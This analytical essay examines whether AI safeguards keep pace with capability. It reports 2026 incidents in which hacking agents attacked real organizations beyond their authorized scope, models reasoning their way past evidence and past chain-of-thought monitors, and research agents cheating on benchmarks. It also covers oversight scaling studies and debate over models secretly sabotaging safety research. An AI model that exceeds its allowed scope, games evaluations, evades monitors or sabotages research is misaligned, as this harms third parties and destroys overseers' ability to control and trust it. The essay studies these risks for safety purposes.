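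It matters whether this was a mistake, because greater capability should reduce mistakes. The copies' answers suggest that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly but failed to while pursuing the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and counts it as misalignment, along with the model's reckless willingness to continue when the task might cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. That makes the pressure on safeguards closer to loophole search than the pressure from the OpenAI agents after their first few hours.

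Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so their rate against a real target may be lower than 30%. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the improvement. This is some evidence that developers can reduce the load on safeguards from one model to the next, at least for a fault they have already identified.

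The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and traced them to agents in a hacking test, some of which had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of the 19 events. It also says that the instructions specified which simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of scope. The programmer Simon Willison, who found that Mythos 5 accounted for most of the other events, calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. AISI's October follow-up nevertheless treats Mythos 5's behaviour as an alignment failure.

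### Two opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI compared GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, with GPT-5.6 Sol. It simulated the whole setting, so the models couldn't reach a real victim, and again ran them without OpenAI's hacking filters. A pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI also reports in its own summary that Astra does this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

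In OpenAI's test, by contrast, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope.

Both results could be correct, because an exploit rate depends on ability as well as inclination. In an invented example, if Sol were able to complete AISI's attack in 10% of runs and did so in 63% of those, its exploit rate would be 6.3%. If Astra were able to in 90% of runs and did so in 32% of those, its rate would be about 29%, more than four times Sol's, even though it was only about half as inclined to attack. In a simpler test, where both models could easily go beyond the target, Astra would look better because of its lower inclination. A difference in instructions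 or in what counted as a violation could also explain the disagreement. AISI's laboratory tests may be relevant too, as they found similar rates of cheating in three successive OpenAI models, between 11 and 14% of runs, according to The Decoder.

AISI's figure matters more to anyone who relies on a barrier, because it counts completed attacks. It is also the clearest result so far of a newer, more capable model putting more load on a boundary than an older one in the same test. But it compares only two models, which differ in training as well as capability.

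OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next. Without failure rates for both versions, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse than the previous version or OpenAI had tested it harder after the summer's incidents.

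### Better aligned and riskier

A developer can claim without contradiction that a new model is both better aligned than the last one and more dangerous. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but also that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *Path to Astra* lists misuse by people and unauthorized action by the model itself as the two routes to severe harm that OpenAI's safeguards must cover at this level of hacking ability.

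For example, suppose an older model attempts something forbidden in one of every 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses 1% of the attempts. One violation in every 100,000 tasks goes unnoticed. A newer model makes an attempt in only one of 4,000 tasks, but the monitor misses 10% of them, so the rate of unnoticed violations is one in 40,000. The newer model misbehaves a quarter as often and causes two and a half times as many unnoticed violations per task. If people also give it ten times as many tasks, there will be 25 times as many. (Each violation may do more harm as well, which is a separate matter from how often it happens.)

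Tests before release may not reveal such a change. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for the model before wider internal use. The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, when Anthropic's staff were using the model under monitoring. The company had worried about long tasks on connected systems, and such tasks are hard to test in a day.

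### What would give a rate per opportunity?

The incidents of 2026 show that agents can break through real boundaries, but they don't show how often agents do so when they have the chance. Anthropic's figures give very different answers, depending on what one divides by:

| What one counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| The 7 runs in all four incidents, among 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
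| The 6 runs disclosed in July, among 141,000 hacking transcripts with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Harmful runs by Mythos 5 in the simulated version of its incident | About 80% |

The first rate is low partly because most of the transcripts contained no opportunity to attack anyone. The last rate is high because Anthropic designed the simulation around a situation in which Mythos 5 had already misbehaved.

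OpenAI hasn't published the exact number of ExploitGym agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 0.8% of 90,000. They didn't decide independently. Nearly every established agent on the message board joined once the attack was under way, so for some purposes it would be more accurate to count one failure that spread.

The Hugging Face data allow a rough comparison of two models at one step, joining the attack. The transcripts of agents that used the main message board include 1,074 from an internal research model, which OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model accounted for about 95% of the 700 attackers and Sol for about 5%, so roughly 60% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 30% of Sol's. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale, so size is an unlikely explanation for the difference.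 Persistence is a more likely one, but Sol's agents may also have had less time.

Unusual test conditions explain part of what happened. Configuration mistakes at Anthropic let its models reach real companies, but they don't explain why the models attacked, or why Mythos 5 continued when the evidence suggested that the systems were real. The missing filters explain more. Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face, and Anthropic says the filters on a later model would have blocked its three main incidents. Ordinary customers' agents would therefore have been less likely to get as far. However, Mythos 5 weakened another safeguard, apparently without trying to. A monitor that Anthropic had designed to read models' reasoning would have missed the case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated led the monitor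 to the same conclusion.

The length of a run also matters. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If a model has a 0.1% chance of crossing a boundary in each hour, it will do so in 0.1% of one-hour runs and 3.3% of 34-hour runs, although its inclination is the same. Developers mostly give long tasks to models that can handle them, so longer runs are partly a result of greater capability. A test of whether a new model behaves worse should hold run length constant, but a forecast of next year's incidents should account for runs getting longer. The same applies to wider permissions and a larger number of runs.

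To estimate a rate per opportunity, developers would have to record at least the following for every run, including the uneventful ones:

- whether the model could have crossed a boundary, and whether doing so would have helped with its task;
- whether the task had an honest solution;
- how long the run lasted, what the model had permission to do and which safeguards were on;
- whether the model attempted to cross the boundary, whether it succeeded and whether anyone noticed.

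Even these records wouldn't show why a model made the attempt. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, a question outside the scope of the six days at OpenAI. If those runs did reinforce it, a change in training might remove the behaviour without making the model less capable.

AISI's September comparison meets several of these conditions because both models faced the same simulated boundary without filters. AISI could separate ability from inclination by also explicitly asking each model to carry out the attack in the simulation. If Sol succeeded in 10% of runs and Astra in 90%, greater ability would account for the whole increase. If both succeeded in 90%, the increase would come from Astra being more inclined to attack, and OpenAI would have to explain why its own tests found the opposite.

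## Can safeguards grow as fast as the load?

The argument for a shrinking margin depends on the assumption that a safeguard's capacity stays the same while the system improves. This holds for a steel beam or a reward model that nobody updates. It may not hold for a monitor that is itself an AI model, because developers can replace the monitor whenever they improve the system it watches.

### Two rates

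Let $c$ be the system's capability, $K(c)$ the safeguard's capacity and $L(c)$ the load on it. The margin is

$$M(c)=K(c)-L(c),$$

and it changes with capability at the rate

$$M'(c)=K'(c)-L'(c).$$

The margin therefore shrinks only when load grows faster than capacity. If the safeguard never changes, as in the argument, $K'$ is zero and any growth in load reduces the margin.

Suppose two companies each use an AI system to write software and a second AI model to review it. At first, each reviewer misses one bad plan in a million, as in the earlier example, so it can face 10,000 bad plans before the risk that one gets through reaches 1%. The first version of each system proposes 1,000 bad plans. At company A, the number of bad plans triples with each new version, while the number the reviewer can handle at that 1% risk doubles. At company B, the number of bad plans doubles with each version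 and the reviewer's capacity triples.

| Version | Margin at A | Safety factor at A | Margin at B | Safety factor at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,000 | 10 | 9,000 | 10 |
| Second | 17,000 | 6.7 | 28,000 | 15 |
| Third | 31,000 | 4.4 | 86,000 | 23 |
| Fourth | 53,000 | 3.0 | 262,000 | 34 |
| Fifth | 79,000 | 2.0 | 794,000 | 51 |
| Sixth | 77,000 | 1.3 | 2,398,000 | 76 |
| Seventh | −89,000 | 0.9 | 7,226,000 | 114 |

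Company B gets safer with every version. Company A also seems to get safer for a while, because its reviewer's capacity starts out much larger than the load, so doubling the capacity adds more plans than tripling the load does. Its margin grows until the fifth version and is gone by the seventh. Its safety factor falls from the start, so company A can notice the problem much earlier by tracking the safety factor than by tracking the margin.

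Nobody can draw these curves for a real AI system because load and capacity usually have no common unit, but researchers have measured some substitutes.

### Rating overseers and the models they oversee

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. They rated both sides with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the other model's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

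$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one.

Engels and colleagues gave each language model one rating as an overseer and another as the model under oversight. They compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected each of the two ratings to stay flat while models were too weak to play a game, rise with general ability, and flatten again once extra ability no longer helped, as in noughts and crosses. The slopes of the rising sections are a version of the two rates. If overseers gained 0.8 points for each point of general ability and the models under oversight gained 0.5, then a 100-point rise in general ability on both sides would move the overseer 30 points further ahead.

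They used four games:

- In Mafia, one model secretly eliminates players while five villagers try to identify it.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a program, which has to pass its normal tests and get past an inspector.
- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, against a monitor that tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

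Engels and colleagues then estimated how well overseers would do against a model 400 points ahead of them in general ability. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer would have a 400-point lead in the game over a model of equal general ability, and both game ratings rise point for point with general ability. If it directly oversees a model 800 points above it in general ability, it is 400 points behind in the game and has a 9% chance of success. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 200 points ahead in the game and has a 76% chance, so the chance that all four succeed is 33%.

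| Game | Side that gained more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Model under oversight | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

At this gap, oversight mostly fails in Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames, even with the best number of steps. In Debate it succeeds slightly more than half the time, about as often as a judge would be right by guessing.

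The slopes are more encouraging, because in three of the games overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. If both sides improved equally, oversight in those games would get easier. In Wargames, the opponent's rating hardly rose with general ability. The low success rate there is probably due more to the game being hard for overseers than to the size of the gap.

Backdoor Code reports the opposite result. The load grew because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no better at fooling the inspector.

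These experiments were very different from real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and playing an AI that escapes in a story is much easier than actually escaping. The estimates also depend on the fitted lines continuing without levelling off. With another set of debate questions, both lines were mostly flat, so the slopes depend on the task as well as on the models.

### Attack and defence per unit of computing

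Another way to compare the two rates is to give attackers and defenders more computing power and see who gains more. FAR.AI, a safety research group, did this with language models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The attacker adds a few tokens to the text to make the model choose the wrong class. Classification has clear right answers, so the researchers could compare very small models with much larger ones.

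The attacks come from outside the model, like attacks on a cipher. But Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* that the results also matter for training, because a model in training can exploit a reward model's errors much as an attacker would. A reward model that is harder to fool therefore has more capacity.

An early version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, July 2024) tested models with up to about 14 billion parameters on six sorting tasks and one task that involved refusing harmful requests. Larger models without special training tended to be harder to fool, but only slightly. Chance differences between training runs could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes even of a tenfold increase. On film reviews, the main attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and one with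 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. But size alone is evidently not a dependable defence, since on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much better. The researchers attacked a model, added the successful attacks to its training data with the correct labels, trained it again and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that they used more in total.

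Howe and colleagues then worked out how much computing an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender did more adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's computing less than doubled what the attacker needed, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their computing. For example, if the computing an attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's, a developer who used 100 times as much for training would force attackers to use only ten times as much.

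But the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend. None of the models in the study had reached that point, and all of them are small by 2026 standards. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher who used to work at FAR.AI, considers the results roughly a draw.

That may overstate how well the defence does, because the comparison is less favourable when the attack changes. The models had trained on attacks at the end of the text. When the attacker put the attack tokens 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. A developer could therefore measure a large gain in capacity against familiar attacks but gain little against a new one. But companies can combine adversarial training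 with filters and other defences that this study didn't include.

A safeguard can even become less effective as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought (its written reasoning) is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Astra is better at resisting users' attempts to make it break its rules.

### Automated alignment research

People still do most of the work of strengthening safeguards, and they don't automatically work faster as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI models, which already help develop their successors, could similarly speed up alignment research. If they could, advances in capability would also make safeguard capacity grow faster.

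Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this in August on ten failures that already had public benchmarks. These included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed training methods. They tried each method on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared what they learned and continued for up to 48 hours.

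The rules barred the agents from seeing the test questions or having the small model copy a stronger one. They also disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The models also improved on benchmarks the agents had never worked with, and the methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

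For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

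In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best data set had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But it was optimizing for the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score. The two models also had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, at 156 and 158, so the result is only weak evidence about how a much weaker overseer would do.

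A benchmark is also a proxy, and agents that optimize for it put load on it. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the model that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from this cheating, but the reviewer and the model that later confirmed the cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8.

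The study covers failures that developers can already define and measure, and it didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is a serious gap, since such training adds much of the load on a proxy. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make trials much longer. In 48 hours, five agents could score about 150 methods that each took half an hour to train, but they would finish only five trials if each took two days. The researchers worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, on which developers get feedback more easily.

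### Learning from failures

Safeguards don't have to keep up at every moment if developers can survive a failure and repair the safeguard afterwards. Garriga-Alonso, who helped prove the results about heavy-tailed errors and KL penalties, argued this in late 2025 in reply to Evan Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, considers most current models fairly well aligned but expects alignment to get much harder.

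Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso's reply that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". When a bridge falls, he says, engineers apply what they learn to the next one. He thinks AI developers can do the same because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need a lot of capital, they improve slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth. Each aligned model can then help align the next, which is only slightly more capable.

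How much this helps depends on which failures developers can learn from. Suppose each new version has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible failure. If that chance stays the same, the risk of at least one such failure is about 50% after 34 versions. Engels and colleagues describe the same calculation as a half-life of human control. If lessons from smaller failures halve the chance with each version, the total risk never reaches 4%. But if half of the original 2% comes from faults that never show up in smaller failures, that half doesn't shrink, and the risk after 34 versions is about 30%.

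The hacking incidents at Anthropic partly support Garriga-Alonso's view. The company survived them, studied them and added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution. However, Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it added these tests only after its models had broken into other organizations' systems.

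Hubinger worries most about a failure that nobody notices. He agrees that a single new model probably couldn't take over the world, but says that a misaligned one wouldn't need to. If developers used it to design its successor, it could sabotage the safety research and pass its own aims on to the successor. For instance, it might reverse the sign of a few experimental results, which takes so little reasoning that a monitor might find nothing suspicious. Each version could then look like a success while the developers learned the wrong lessons.

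Another researcher in the discussion objected that a model which had to keep all sabotage out of its written reasoning could do far less damage. Developers could also cross-check its results and set traps for it, so it would have to think carefully to avoid being caught. That seems right for elaborate sabotage, but less so for something as simple as changing a sign.

Hubinger thinks developers might learn to detect misalignment reliably and still have no good way to remove it, because training a model against the detector might only teach the model to pass its checks. Gillen had the same fear about tests.

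Hubinger and the researcher who objected about sabotage also disagree about how much capability grows from one model to the next. Hubinger argues that capability grows exponentially, so the gap between successive models keeps widening, making it harder for the older model to oversee the newer one. The researcher replies that this depends on how capability is measured. On Elo-style ratings, progress has been roughly linear, which means that each model beats its predecessor about as often as that predecessor beat the one before. Hubinger points instead to the length of tasks that models can complete and to AI revenue, both of which have grown exponentially.

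Neither ratings nor task length was designed to measure oversight. If oversight depends on the difference in ratings between the overseer and the model it checks, as Engels and colleagues assume, steady progress in ratings would keep the gap between successive models constant. But if it depends on how much of a long task an overseer can check, longer tasks could make oversight harder even when ratings rise steadily.

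Using each model to check the next also brings back the problem of shared faults. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes. If a second reviewer's errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the two come from the same base model, and half of the misses are due to a flaw they share, both will miss at least 5%. Adding more copies won't bring the rate below that. Better training can reduce the errors developers know about but leave the shared flaw in place, so the overseer may improve in every test without getting much better where it is weakest. Mixing different kinds of models and keeping people involved should help. Hubinger says Anthropic still relies extensively on people to catch alignment problems.

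He nevertheless agrees that the main hope is to have each model help align the next, and that this has a reasonable chance of working. Transformer quotes his colleague Jan Leike, who also wants safeguards to evolve along with the models. Leike adds that alignment is still "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

### Methods that need no continual innovation

Christiano sets a stricter standard in *Scalable AI control*, an essay on Arbital. He says researchers shouldn't be satisfied with methods that will eventually break down or need "continuous innovation in order to keep pace with AI capabilities". Fixing safeguards after each failure doesn't meet this standard, because each fix may need a new idea.

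He accepts methods that need adjustment over time. A method could make each new system 1% harder to deploy, or take a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem, and still pass. Longer cipher keys would easily pass. A method fails if it depends on unknown future insights, or on an amount of work that is large compared with all AI research.

In one of his examples, a system learns from a button that the user presses when it does a task well. This works while the user can judge the results. Once the system is a world-class party planner, it will produce the plan that looks best to the user, which may not lead to the best party. It may also find ways to manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button, so developers would have to keep inventing new defences.

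His other example fails without becoming dangerous. A car that learns to drive by copying people will never drive much better than they do, however good the learning method becomes. It will even copy their split-second delay in reacting to brake lights. Competitors will eventually build better cars by giving the system a goal and letting it work out how to drive. Capping how hard a system optimizes, as a quantilizer does, can also sacrifice some performance to limit the load on safeguards.

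Christiano tests a method by imagining that systems keep getting better at maximizing their reward while people make no progress in designing rewards, which amounts to setting $K'$ to zero. He considers this implausible as a forecast, and even guesses that AI would turn out all right if nobody did any special work on control. He compares himself to an engineer thinking about safety features for next year's car. Expecting the car to have all reasonable safety features doesn't help the engineer, because somebody has to think of them first. On this view, assuming fixed capacity is a way to find out which safeguards would break if nobody improved them.

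Automated researchers complicate Christiano's distinction because they could make innovation a routine part of the method. At $4 an hour per agent, their cost might easily be small compared with that of the rest of AI research. But so far they have done this only for failures that a benchmark had already identified.
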